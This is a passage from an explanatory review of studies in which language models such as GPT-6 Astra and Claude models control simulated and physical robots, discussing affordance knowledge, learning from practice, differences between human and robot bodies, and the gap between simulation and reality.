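| Each motion stops after about 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 47 |
| Readings of finger position and force | 39.8 | 41 |
| Estimated depth images | 42.4 | 16 |
| Astra can run code; no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 15* |

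\* Within the first 100 decisions of each attempt.

Each version had only one run, so differences of two or three points between versions may be due to chance. But the total gain of 20 points came without any change to Astra itself.

Stopping each motion early raised Astra's score on precision tasks from 9.4 to 25.0, close to that of DM0.5, the robot policy that had easily beaten Astra on precision in September. This helped mainly because the motion-planning software occasionally produced a wild plan, and the arm would sweep across the table before Astra received another image. Some of what looked like poor motor control in a language model was therefore a fault in the planning software, and Astra's September scores understate how precise it could be.

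The depth images cut Astra's empty grasps by more than half, whereas similar images had not helped the July models. Astra's images came from a program that estimates distance from an ordinary photograph. The estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they usually showed correctly which surface was nearer, and this seems to have been enough. With accurate depth from the simulator, Astra made 17 empty grasps, no fewer than with the estimates. Astra may be better than the older Claude models at reading such images. But Wang and colleagues also supplied the cameras' positions and a few extra gripper readings in the same step, so the images may not account for all of the improvement. Neither kind of depth image made Astra drop objects less often.

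The last step deliberately gave Astra both code and extra decisions. Astra used the code almost entirely for geometry, mostly to calculate an object's position from where it appeared in one or two images. In one attempt at putting tubes in a rack, its gripper went to within 1.2 mm of a tube's calculated centre. That attempt scored 100, compared with 40 for the same layout without code. It took 57 decisions instead of 65, so the extra decisions allowed can't explain that improvement, though they may explain some of the improvement elsewhere.

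When Wang and colleagues let Astra keep every image, they also moved each attempt into one continuous session in OpenAI's agent software. The move did not help without the full history, so they credit the gain to the combination. In the October report, by contrast, Astra's success on RoboDojo rose from 15.6% to 21.1% when it kept only the latest four exchanges and a short summary of the rest. Both changes may have helped Astra find the relevant parts of its history, in which case the content of its memory would matter more than the amount.

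### What affordance knowledge could still explain

The cursor gave no information about what plates or stoves are for, yet it raised Mythos Preview's success fivefold, so the model must already have known enough about the objects to succeed in those extra attempts. Astra must also have known enough for the tasks it could complete with end-effector positions but not with joint angles. For these models, missing measurements and awkward commands caused many failures that could otherwise be mistaken for ignorance of affordances.

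But most of these tasks require little knowledge of affordances. An instruction to put the plate on the stove already specifies which object to use and where it goes. A model that can do this once it has a cursor might still fail if it were asked to stop papers blowing off a desk and had to choose a heavy object itself.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing affordance knowledge directly, by supplying it to Astra. One program proposed up to eight grips for each object, and another worked out which surfaces each arm could reach. They drew the results onto the camera images in four ways, none of which beat depth images alone. The best version scored 42.1, compared with 42.4 for depth images alone, and made 34 empty grasps, compared with 16. The added information may have been redundant, or the extra markings may have made the images harder to interpret. The rise in empty grasps means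 the second explanation is at least partly right, so the test doesn't establish that Astra already had this knowledge.

Once Astra had better measurements, gaps in its knowledge became more visible. In *JustRUA*'s final version, 21 of 42 tasks still scored below 50, some for more than one reason. The most common cause, in eight tasks, was a plan that didn't suit the arm. For example, Astra was right that tilting a container pours out the liquid, but it tried tipping the container forwards, which this arm does badly, when tipping it sideways would have worked. Six tasks involved collisions, six involved objects slipping out of the gripper, and in five the instructions or the scoring seemed to be at fault.

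Differences between models can also look like differences in knowledge. In *ASPIRE* (2026), several models wrote programs to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra had the gripper hold the mug by its handle and slide it in upright, and succeeded in 96% and 98% of 50 attempts. Claude Opus 5 had the gripper hold the mug by the rim, so it had to go in on its side. The handle then stuck out and the door jammed, and only 16% of attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 left the mug on top of the microwave, as if the door were there.

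The programs ran without waiting for the models, so slow reactions can't explain these results. Opus 5 chose a grip that works for mugs in general but not for this microwave, which is a failure of situated judgement. Opus 4.6's failure is harder to diagnose. Its training data surely included plenty of text about microwaves with doors at the front, so it may have misread the image or failed to use that knowledge.

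Researchers could test why Opus 4.6 put the mug on the microwave's roof by adding one sentence to its input, saying that the microwave opens at the front, and changing nothing else. If Opus 4.6 then put the mug inside, it had either lacked that fact or failed to apply it. If it still put the mug on the roof, the problem would more likely be finding the opening or getting the gripper to it. The written steps that helped Astra in the GPT-GEAR study were similar, but they supplied a whole plan rather than one fact about an object.

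## Whether practice can supply what text leaves out

Some facts about objects, such as how slippery a particular wet mug is, are easiest to learn by trying. A language model can also try things and record the results in its input as notes, pictures or code, without any change to its weights. If models can learn affordances this way, supporters of learning by acting and supporters of transfer disagree less than they seem to. Both could be right, since reading alone may not be enough, but a model that has read a great deal may need only a little practice.

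### Turning recordings into a package of notes

The broadest test of this idea is the simulation half of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which ran GPT-6 Astra on twelve benchmarks in October 2026. On most of them, Astra first studied recordings of successful attempts, the same recordings used to train specialised policies, and then wrote a "knowledge package" for each task. For a few benchmarks, the packages came partly or wholly from earlier exploration or practice.

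The researchers didn't tell Astra what to keep, but the packages had much the same contents:

- written guidance on the steps and their order
- recorded motions and grips
- pictures of the task at various stages
- Python programs for calculating movements
- checks for whether a step has worked, with remedies if it hasn't
- details of the robot and its units

The researchers then made no further changes to the package. Each test attempt began in a new session with that package, and nothing Astra found out in one attempt carried over to the next.

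During an attempt, Astra typically read the guidance, used one of its programs to fetch a recorded motion, adapted the motion to the scene and compared the result with the pictures. In a task that required two robot hands to put a ball in a box, the working height differed from that in the recordings by 4–5 cm. Astra adjusted the joints to compensate but did not change how the two hands supported the ball.

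On four tasks from SIMPLE, a benchmark for humanoid robots, Astra succeeded 70.8% of the time without its packages and 90.8% with them, so the packages removed about two thirds of its failures. But for SIMPLE, Astra had kept the complete numerical recordings, along with programs for cutting out and modifying pieces of them. Before it moved, it therefore already had much of the judgement about how to move, in a form it could execute. The result is strong evidence that Astra can adapt someone else's successful movements, but much weaker evidence that it can discover successful movements itself.

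Results are mixed on whether demonstrations help. In September, Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration lowered Astra's success rate on RoboDojo. In the October report's comparison, also on RoboDojo, packages raised the rate from 15.6% to 29.7%, though Astra used nearly four times as many tokens. Ten recordings and time to write programs may be more useful than one recording pasted into the input.

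### Ordinary and tenfold step budgets

A step budget is the number of movements a test allows before it counts the attempt as failed. The researchers scored Astra at each benchmark's standard budget. If Astra had neither succeeded nor failed irreversibly by then, they let the same attempt continue up to ten times that budget. Astra kept its memory of the attempt, but any mess it had made also remained.

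| Benchmark | What it tests | Best earlier result | Astra, standard budget | Astra, up to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Altered household tasks | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Long++ | Household tasks amid clutter | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Chains of 9 to 16 skills | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| RoboDojo | A wide mixture, with two arms | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
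| RoboLab (no package) | Mostly picking and placing | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| SIMPLE | Humanoid tasks | 92.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| BEHAVIOR | Long household chores | 14.8% | 37.0% | – |
| DexJoCo | Tools and robot hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| Bench2Dex | Two robot hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| VLN-CE R2R | Following a route | 81.3% | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| VLN-CE RxR | Following a longer description | 76.5% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
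| LHPR-VLN | Long trips with several stops | 5.3% | 25.4% | 28.9% |

The last column isn't a fair comparison with the earlier results, which all used the standard budget. Astra's lead in the second-to-last column doesn't measure the value of the packages, because the researchers did not report results without them on most benchmarks.

RoboDojo best shows how far a package carries over, because its eight "open" tasks have no demonstrations. For those tasks, Astra wrote one shared package from 340 recordings of the other 34 tasks.

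| RoboDojo group | Recordings studied | Standard budget | Up to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Same task | 28.3% | 75.0% |
| Precision | Same task | 15.0% | 87.5% |
| Long tasks | Same task | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Memory | Same task | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Open tasks | Other tasks only | 15.0% | 67.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' September results, obtained without demonstrations, allow a rough comparison. Within the standard budget, Astra with a package did better than in September on precision (15% against 4%), long tasks (20% against 8%) and memory (70% against 39%), and worse on open tasks (15% against 31%). The shared package may not have done any harm, since the two tests connected Astra to the robot differently and the October test included only 40 attempts at open tasks. But there's no sign that studying 34 tasks helped with the other eight.

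### Why more steps help

Suppose a robot is hanging a mug on a peg, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and a failure leaves everything as it was. If the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The robot gets from 20% to 89% without learning anything. All it needs is to notice that the mug isn't on the peg.

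Astra's results on RoboDojo's long tasks, 20% and then 90%, match this calculation almost exactly, but partly by luck, because an average over different tasks should rise more slowly. If Astra succeeded 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average would also start at 20%, but ten attempts would raise it only to about 50%. Reaching 90% means that Astra could do nearly all the long tasks, given time.

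Some of the gain probably came from finishing a first attempt rather than starting a second. RoboDojo's standard budgets allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, which suits a policy that moves smoothly, but Astra could move each gripper at most 5 cm per command and often stopped to look. It completed none of five attempts at building a tower within the standard budget, and four of the five with the larger one.

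Astra also changed its approach after failures, which the calculation leaves out. In a DexJoCo task that involved folding a pair of glasses, it switched to gripping them from the side, checked its hold with a small lift, and succeeded after the standard budget had run out. Astra was learning from practice here, though the learning lasted for only one attempt.

The extra steps carry no time penalty only because the simulator waits for the model. RoboDojo attempts with the larger budget averaged more than three and a half hours and about 39 million tokens.

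### Repeated errors and spilled liquid

The calculation is correct only if failures are independent. If a model has the wrong idea and acts on it every time, its chance of success is 0.2 after ten attempts, the same as after one.

In several tasks, Astra misjudged whether it had succeeded. When hanging mugs, it once concluded that a mug was hung because the handle and peg overlapped in the camera image, although the peg did not pass through the handle. In a jigsaw task, it judged that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, but when it noticed that the test hadn't ended, it kept adjusting them and pulled them apart again. A model that makes this kind of error can't choose a sensible next attempt.

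A record of past attempts helps a model avoid repeating failed actions. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes a test in which Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a history of its actions, but in only two without the history. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept trying the same failed placement. Four layouts are very few, but the explanation is plausible, since a model that gets nearly the same image and no record of failing is likely to choose the same action.

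Failures that nobody can undo break the assumption in another way. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, ruins the task with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of success within ten attempts is then

0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹) ≈ 0.65,

and even unlimited attempts would raise it only to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

On RoboDojo's task of pouring liquid into a cup, Astra succeeded in three of five attempts with either budget. In one failure, the cup tipped over early on. Astra stood it up and kept pouring, but the spilled liquid was gone. In another task, it put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

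Extra steps also made little difference to long trips through buildings. The success rate on LHPR-VLN rose from 25.4% to 28.9%, whereas ten independent attempts would have raised it to about 95%. Some buildings were no doubt harder than others, but Astra also sometimes lost track of its plan and wandered, and extra steps do little to fix that.

### A tap that has to be turned

The October report also describes Astra controlling a robot in a simulated apartment to do household tasks without demonstrations. One of its failures was a very clear case of not learning an affordance. Astra kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, while the sink filled and overflowed.

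In another episode, Astra opened the refrigerator to get some bacon and held the door with one hand. From where the robot stood, the door blocked its other arm. Astra let go of the door to reach in, and the door swung shut. Its training text must have included plenty about taps and refrigerators, but Astra lacked judgement about this particular tap and about where this robot had to stand. In both cases it kept adjusting the same motion instead of trying a different kind. The researchers chose these episodes to illustrate failures and give no failure rate, so the episodes don't show how often Astra would discover the right action.

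Astra can learn by experiment elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar abstract games whose rules a player must work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward notes it chose, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

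The difference may lie in what a failed action reveals. In a game with a few distinct moves, a move that does nothing rules out one possibility. When a robot pushes a tap's handle and it doesn't move, the handle may be stiff, the gripper may have slipped, or pushing may be the wrong action. A person would feel which of these was the cause.

### Practice with and without a demonstration

In November, *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated the benefit of being shown a task from the benefit of practising it, which none of the October results does. In the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, with fixed weights, controlled a simulated two-armed robot on the 50 tasks of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark.

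The model first studies one recording of a task and writes a plain-text memory. It practises in the recorded scene until it succeeds repeatedly, then moves on to new layouts. If it fails on one, another copy of the model revises the memory, and the revision is kept only if it lets the robot succeed on that layout. Practice ends when enough recent first attempts have succeeded, and the memory is frozen.

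A separate program rejects any memory that contains coordinates, so each memory has to describe a grip relative to the object rather than a point in the room. For example, it might name the side from which to approach a handle and the part to hold.

With these memories, Sol succeeded in 83.6% of attempts in plain scenes and 83.2% in scenes with random textures, lighting and clutter, though it had practised only in plain ones. Notes about handles should still apply when the surroundings look different. The best trained policy in the comparison succeeded in 81.5% of attempts in plain scenes and 41.8% in the randomised ones.

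Fang and colleagues then removed parts of the method on ten of the tasks, with 200 attempts for each version.

| What the model had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The instruction only | 68.0% |
| One demonstration, no practice | 69.0% |
| One demonstration and practice | 78.5% |
| Practice, no demonstration | 56.5% |

The demonstration alone made almost no difference, but practice after it added 9.5 points. Practice without the demonstration was apparently worse than no practice.

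These differences are less precise than they look. When Fang and colleagues repeated the full learning process, the third figure came out at 86.0%, so two runs can differ by nearly as much as practice added. The 56.5% should be compared with the 86.0% from that second run. It includes zeros on two tasks that the model never learned, and the average on the other eight was about 71%. The version without a demonstration also lacked a final check that compares the finished scene with the recording.

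Practice alone fully solved three tasks, including turning a switch and pressing an alarm clock. These take one short action with an immediate result, so a model can find the right action by trying a few. In a longer task, a failure doesn't show which of a dozen choices was wrong. A demonstration provides a set of choices that worked at least once, and practice can then correct them one at a time.

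Sol still had more to learn after practice. Fang and colleagues attributed 75 of its 166 failures in the main test to its knowledge. For example, its stored method for placing a phone left the phone leaning. When the model reviewed its own results and wrote further guidance, it gained a net 18 successes in 170 attempts at the weakest tasks. Two more rounds added 8 and 4.

This result challenges the strongest form of the view that affordances must be learned by acting. Bisk and colleagues suggested that much of what people learn from handling things can't be put into words. Here, the results of practice were recorded in a text file, and reading the file improved the robot's handling. But the robot's software already included routines for gripping, placing and planning a path, so the notes were needed for choosing and adjusting grips, not for describing how a finger should move.

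Other researchers use practice to update the model's weights. Physical Intelligence argues that a robot can easily learn from demonstrations to succeed half the time, but needs practice to succeed every time. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026), a vision-language model trained in simulation with a two-armed robot then succeeded in 55.9% of attempts on RoboLab-120 with a single arm it had never used, close to Astra's 57.1% without a package. This kind of training seems to teach a model a general skill in moving objects, whereas Astra's packages mostly contain instructions for particular tasks.

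### Five practice runs with a humanoid

Astra's packages came mostly from other people's recordings, and Sol's practice began with one. In a benchmark from late November, models have only their own experience to work from. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

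For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. Afterwards it keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten more new scenes, starting each with a fresh copy of those files. The room, lighting and layout differ every time, and so do details of the task, such as the melody to play.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. All three had very uneven abilities, which these scores don't show.

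| Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the melody | Most models succeeded in most episodes; Astra in all ten |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | Astra succeeded in all ten |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack | 5 dishes in the rack in 90 episodes, all models together |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model finished with a single item in the machine |

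The results don't divide neatly into success at thinking and failure at handling. The piano and the abacus do require some reasoning, but Astra also had a perfect record at fitting a part onto a cart, which is a handling task. And every model presumably knew that dishes go in a dishwasher.

How well each task suits practice explains more. A piano key goes down when a finger presses it in the right place and comes back up by itself. Earlier wrong notes do no harm because only the last notes count, and an abacus bead can slide back. But a dish can slip out of the hand, and a shirt changes shape when the fingers close on it, so the next attempt starts with the object in a different position or shape. Five episodes is also very little practice for finding a grip that works on cloth.

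Practice plainly wasn't enough for the dishwasher and the laundry, but it is less certain what it contributed to the successes. The models can't have stored the answers, because the melodies and sums changed. A useful file might have contained a program that moves a fingertip to any key, which would work for every melody. All the final scores come after practice, so we can't tell from them what a model learned in the five episodes and what it could do already. Testing the same model with its files deleted would help separate the two.

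### An affordance or a procedure

A procedure is a series of steps that has worked, such as closing the gripper on the handle and lifting. Knowing the affordance means knowing why those steps work with this mug and this gripper. A robot that knows only the procedure will behave the same as one that knows the affordance until something those steps depend on changes.

So far the evidence suggests that practice mostly supplies procedures. Astra's clearest gain from a package was on SIMPLE, where the package included complete recordings of the movements. Its package for RoboDojo's open tasks did not visibly help within the standard budget. Fang and colleagues' memories are closer to affordances, since they refer to parts of objects and still work in new layouts, but each memory is still specific to a single task with the same kinds of object.

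Models may still be able to use a statement about an affordance. 华尔街见闻 reports that a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both arms once someone told it to hold the handles. Practice could in principle lead a model to write that instruction for itself, but the model might not then apply it to a different pot or to a heavy tray.

To tell the two apart, researchers could let a model practise lifting a mug by its handle, freeze its notes and then change the mug. Moving it to another table wouldn't be informative, because a well-written procedure would still work. Three other changes would be:

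- **The handle has broken off.** The stored steps no longer apply, but a model that had learned how wide its gripper opens and how thin the china is should take the mug by the rim.
- **The mug is glued to the table.** It looks the same. A model that had learned what lifting depends on should stop after a gentle pull and look for the reason.
- **The job is different.** The model has to stop papers blowing away, and nobody mentions the mug.

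The same model would also have to attempt each version without its notes, since it may have learned from text that people can lift a mug by the rim. Suppose it lifts the broken mug in 50% of attempts without notes. If its notes raise this to 80%, it has learned something from practice about mugs and its gripper beyond the original steps. If they lower it to 20% because the model keeps reaching for the missing handle, it has learned only the original steps.

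## Whether affordances described for human bodies hold for robot bodies

What a language model learns from text and images about using objects is mostly about human bodies, because people write about what hands can grip and legs can climb, and most pictures of objects in use show people using them. Gibson defined an affordance as depending on the body that acts, so a statement that is true for people may be false for a robot. A model may also miss something a robot can do because nobody thought to write it down.

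### A boundary at human size

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, found that the answers of models without bodies partly reflect the human body. They first asked 528 people which of 24 objects, from an apple to an aeroplane, allow each of 14 actions, such as grasping, throwing or sitting. They then described each object by 14 numbers, the shares of people who accepted each action. Objects of neighbouring sizes mostly had similar numbers, but the similarity fell to about zero between objects averaging 77 cm across and those averaging 146 cm. People grasp, hold and throw things smaller than themselves, and sit or stand on larger ones.

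When another 100 people imagined having a cat's or an elephant's body, the boundary moved towards smaller objects for the cat's body and, less certainly, towards larger ones for the elephant's.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions from the objects' names alone. Their answers dipped in the same place as people's, but less deeply, and only GPT-4's dip was statistically significant, and only barely. Two older models, BERT and GPT-2, had no such dip. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how large a body built for it might be, its answer was about 168 cm.

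Learning from text therefore seems to give a model's answers a human scale by default. Feng and colleagues warn that this could cause problems in robots and self-driving cars that aren't human-sized. But they gave the cat and elephant instructions only to people, so their study doesn't show whether a model would adjust its answers if given a description of a different body.

### Six robots with one skill each

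Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), at the University of Bristol, tested this directly in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*. They collected 774 labelled appearances of 100 objects, such as books, pebbles and metal rods, mostly in images from a small robot's viewpoint. Fourteen of the objects came from real footage and the other 86 from synthetic images and video. They showed the images to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 with a few sentences describing a robot, and asked each model to list the objects it saw and what that robot could do with them.

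Six of the robots were small, with wheeled bases and no humanlike arms or legs, and each could do one thing: scoop, push, lift, cut, pick or collect. The seventh was a humanoid with the abilities of a person. The Bristol team had not yet built the six tools, so human annotators decided which answers were right, and no robot tested them.

The models often missed things a robot could do, especially unusual ones, but rarely predicted an ability it lacked. They did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction items. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contains many pictures of people handling food and balls.

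The models overestimated what two of the robots could do. The lifting robot, a cylinder 50 cm tall, could raise an object only if it could get underneath it, but GPT-5 and Claude listed things lying on the ground. The description gave the robot's height, which was enough to infer that it couldn't fit under a ball on the floor. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic and wood, but the models also listed golf balls, screwdrivers and pots of paint. Some of these answers are more reasonable than they seem, because many screwdrivers have plastic handles.

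The study scored each model with the F1 measure,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts the affordances a model correctly listed, *FP* those it wrongly listed and *FN* those it missed. This is harsh on the lifting robot, which could lift only 11 of the 774 items. A model that found all 11 and wrongly added just 5% of the rest, or 38 items, would score 22/60, about 0.37.

It is also hard to tell whether the misses reflect caution, because a model that overlooked a pebble got the same mark as one that judged it too heavy. With the humanoid, the models often suggested throwing or squeezing an object, which a person can do, and lost marks because the annotators had listed only pushing, picking and lifting. Because of this scoring, Gemini's averages of 0.36 for the humanoid and 0.50 for the other robots don't show how much a human-like body helps.

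The models recognised pushing much more reliably for the pushing robot than for the humanoid, which Jones and colleagues attribute to the description of the pushing robot's body. But that description mentioned a mechanism for pushing, so it also gave the models the answer. A simple description of the robot's task raised average scores on the real footage by a further 0.03 to 0.1.

### A mug that fits only the wider gripper

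Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, compared human judgements with a robot's performance in simulation. They used an existing data set in which people had marked the parts of household objects that someone could grasp or wrap a hand around. A simulated arm tried to pick the objects up at points on those parts, approaching each point from five directions. A point counted as usable if at least one attempt lifted the object stably.

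The study used two versions of the same two-fingered gripper, one opening to 85 mm and the other to 140 mm. By its measurements, both can close around a soup can 68 mm across, but only the wider one can hold a coffee can 102 mm across and two of the three mugs listed. Neither can close around the body of a large pitcher. The marks people had made on the mugs were right for human hands and for the wider gripper, but on two of the mugs they were wrong for the narrower one.

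Yaseen and colleagues then trained a small neural network, not a language model, to predict the usable parts of an object from its three-dimensional shape. One version also received 21 numbers describing the robot: four for the space it could reach, five for the gripper and twelve for the limits of its joints. They scored each prediction from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct region.

Adding the 21 numbers that describe the robot's body raised the average overlap by 1.18 points. For wrapping grips, overlap rose from 64.32 to 65.12. Gains this small could be due to chance in training. They are also unsurprising, because the two robots had the same arm and differed only in how wide the gripper opened. The description would matter more for robots with less similar bodies.

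The data from each gripper mattered far more than the description. A network trained only on the narrow gripper's attempts found 27% of the surface that the wider gripper could wrap around, though nearly everything it marked was correct. The narrow gripper had rarely succeeded at such grips, so the network had few examples of them. This is a problem for the view that affordances must be learned by acting, because a robot can't learn from its own trials what a different body could do.

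The reverse test, which used a network trained on the wider gripper's attempts, is harder to interpret. Of the points the network marked for wrapping, 99.8% were correct, even though one would expect it to mark many mugs that the narrow gripper can't hold. Perhaps few of the test objects were too big for the narrow gripper but small enough for the wider one.

### One jar and three bodies

Take a full glass jar that weighs 700 grams and is 90 mm across, with a flat metal lid 70 mm across. An adult can pick it up around the glass. A gripper that opens 85 mm can't, but it can close on the lid. A suction cup can also lift the jar by the lid, without closing on anything. Its holding force is the difference in air pressure multiplied by the area of the cup. For a cup 40 mm across and a pressure difference of 60,000 pascals, this is

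60,000 × π × 0.02² ≈ 75 newtons,

about eleven times the jar's weight.

| State of the jar | Adult's hand | Gripper opening 85 mm | Suction cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid screwed on | Lifts it by the glass | Lifts it by the lid | Lifts it by the lid |
| Lid resting loosely | Lifts it by the glass | Lifts only the lid | Lifts only the lid |
| Lid off | Lifts it by the glass | Lifts it by the rim, with one finger inside | Lifts it only if the cup seals against the curved side |

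A person can pick up the jar by hand whether or not the lid is tight, but the narrow gripper and the suction cup can lift it only if the lid is tight. The advice "Pick up a jar by the middle" works for people but is useless for the narrow gripper. A model that relied on human experience might also reject lifting a jar by the top of its lid, which is the suction cup's best method.

### Right hands and eye-level cameras

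A robot's body also determines what it can see. In ENACT, where models put scenes or changes from robot recordings in order, Wang and colleagues varied the simulated camera. GPT-5 mini did significantly worse with wide-angle and fisheye lenses. Its score on ordering images fell by 13 percentage points when the camera was raised half a metre above its normal 1.75 m, while lowering the camera by 25 cm made no significant difference. They conclude that models do better with human-like views. But wide lenses also make objects look smaller, so people might do worse with them too. Changing the robot's colour, including to a human skin tone, had no significant effect.

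Wang and colleagues also report that the models favour right-handed actions, as most people do. When ordering images, GPT-5 mini mistook 9.38% of left-hand changes for right-hand changes, but only 4.67% of right-hand changes for left-hand ones.

This is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because the study's standard errors imply that the questions contained about 1.75 times as many right-hand changes as left-hand ones. Suppose there are 100 left-hand changes and 175 right-hand ones, and a model mistakes nine of each kind for the other. Its error rates would be 9% for the left hand and about 5% for the right, close to the reported figures, even though it favours neither hand.

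Newer models can sometimes use a viewpoint that people don't have. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra had to put a flower in a vase using physical arms with cameras on their wrists. When it had only one arm, the camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and Astra dropped the flower beside it. When it had two, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, then put the flower in. According to the report, recordings of human operators rarely contain such a move because the operators watch the scene with their own eyes.

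General models can sometimes control robots whose bodies are very unlike ours. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 84 simulated tasks with seven kinds of robot body. Claude Opus 5.5 completed three of the four tasks with flying robots, but only 7 of the 58 tasks that involved handling things with robot arms or hands. If human-centred training were the main limit on models, we might expect them to do worst with the least human-like robots. However, the tasks differed between bodies and each model had one attempt at each, so these results can't show that flying robots are easier for Claude.

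### Telling a model about its body

The obvious remedy is to tell the model that its gripper opens to 85 mm. Any current model can then work out that a 90 mm jar won't fit. Without that information, the surrounding software may hide the problem. If a command would open the gripper too wide, the software that Leet and colleagues used would reduce the width to one within the gripper's range, but the jar still wouldn't fit.

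Correct figures for the robot's body are of limited use unless the model also knows the jar's size. If it estimates the width from an image, a 5% error in the distance produces a 5% error in the width. The model could then judge an 82 mm jar, which would fit, to be 86 mm across and too wide.

Kemmeren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers changed with the robot's size and weight, but this doesn't show that the answers were correct. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVLM*, checked whether models were right about one aspect of the body, asking them what six robot arms could reach. For some tests they added a map that greyed out everything beyond the arm's reach, which they calculated from the lengths of its parts and the limits of its joints.

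The map raised GPT-4o's score only from 57.0 to 61.3, even though the geometry was already worked out in it, so GPT-4o probably had trouble reading the map. A small model that Zhou and colleagues trained on such maps scored 71.0 overall. On the two physical arms, which were not in its training data, it scored 64.1 and 63.0, below the 66.6 and 68.1 that GPT-4o scored with the map. Training mainly helped with the simulated arms in the training data.

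GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than those models, but in October 2026 it still hit things with its two-armed robot despite having a description of the robot's body. While moving a book across a desk in the simulated apartment where it let a sink overflow, it knocked other things to the floor with its arm and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. It planned for the gripper and neglected the rest of the arm. It saw only through the robot's own cameras, so it may not have known where the elbow was.

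On a physical robot with fingered hands, Astra failed to grasp an object in all three attempts. After people wrote basic grasping movements for the robot, Astra succeeded in three out of three. Six attempts are few, but the result suggests that Astra lacked a usable way to close the fingers. The written movements gave it much more than a list of dimensions would have. For another robot, Astra wrote its own description of the body after reading the manufacturer's documents and checking the sensors and controllers. The researchers didn't test how much that description helped.

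Experience with many robot bodies may make human examples more useful. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, calls turning human demonstrations into robot actions "highly non-trivial" because the two differ in form and meaning. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, however, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used no special method for matching hands to grippers. They trained π0.5 on a few hours of video of people doing each task, together with recordings of robots doing similar tasks. The model's success rate at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%.

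The human video helped π0.5 only when the model had already trained on a wide enough variety of scenes, tasks and robots. Kareer and colleagues treated each human hand as the end of a robot arm, using the positions of the palm and two fingers. They couldn't reliably tell from the video how far a hand was open, so π0.5 learned only from robot data when to open and close its gripper.

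## Whether success in simulation carries over to real objects

Most of the robots that language models have controlled exist only in simulators, where motors don't overheat, objects rarely break and the simulation can pause while the model computes its next action. A model that reliably lifts a simulated mug may drop a real one. In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported some of GPT-6 Astra's best simulated scores and described trials in which Astra controlled eight physical robots.

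### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator usually gives each pair of surfaces a fixed coefficient of friction. At a coefficient of 0.3, a gripper must press with about 6 newtons per finger to hold the 118-gram mug that robotics laboratories use when it contains 250 grams of coffee. If the mug is wet and the real coefficient is 0.15, the gripper needs 12 newtons per finger, so the 6-newton grip that worked in simulation will let the mug slip.

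Small errors matter more when parts have to fit together. Suppose a plug has pins 20 mm long and the holes in the socket are 0.4 mm wider than the pins. Each pin must start within 0.2 mm of the centre of its hole, and once inside it can tilt by at most about 1° (0.4/20 radians). Many simulators calculate contact by letting objects overlap slightly and then pushing them apart. An overlap of a fraction of a millimetre is harmless when a robot drops a block into a bowl, but it can be as large as the gap around a pin.

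Cloth is hard to simulate because every fold changes where the cloth touches the table and itself. A common method models cloth as a net of linked points. The net drapes convincingly but may stick or bunch up differently from a real T-shirt.

Physical sensors and motors are also less reliable than simulated ones. In one trial, the shiny buttons of a washing machine spoiled the distance readings from a robot's wrist camera. In another, a humanoid picked up a toy even though none of its 26 arm movements had reached the commanded position. The median error was about 4°, which at the shoulder would put a hand 50 cm away about 3.5 cm off target.

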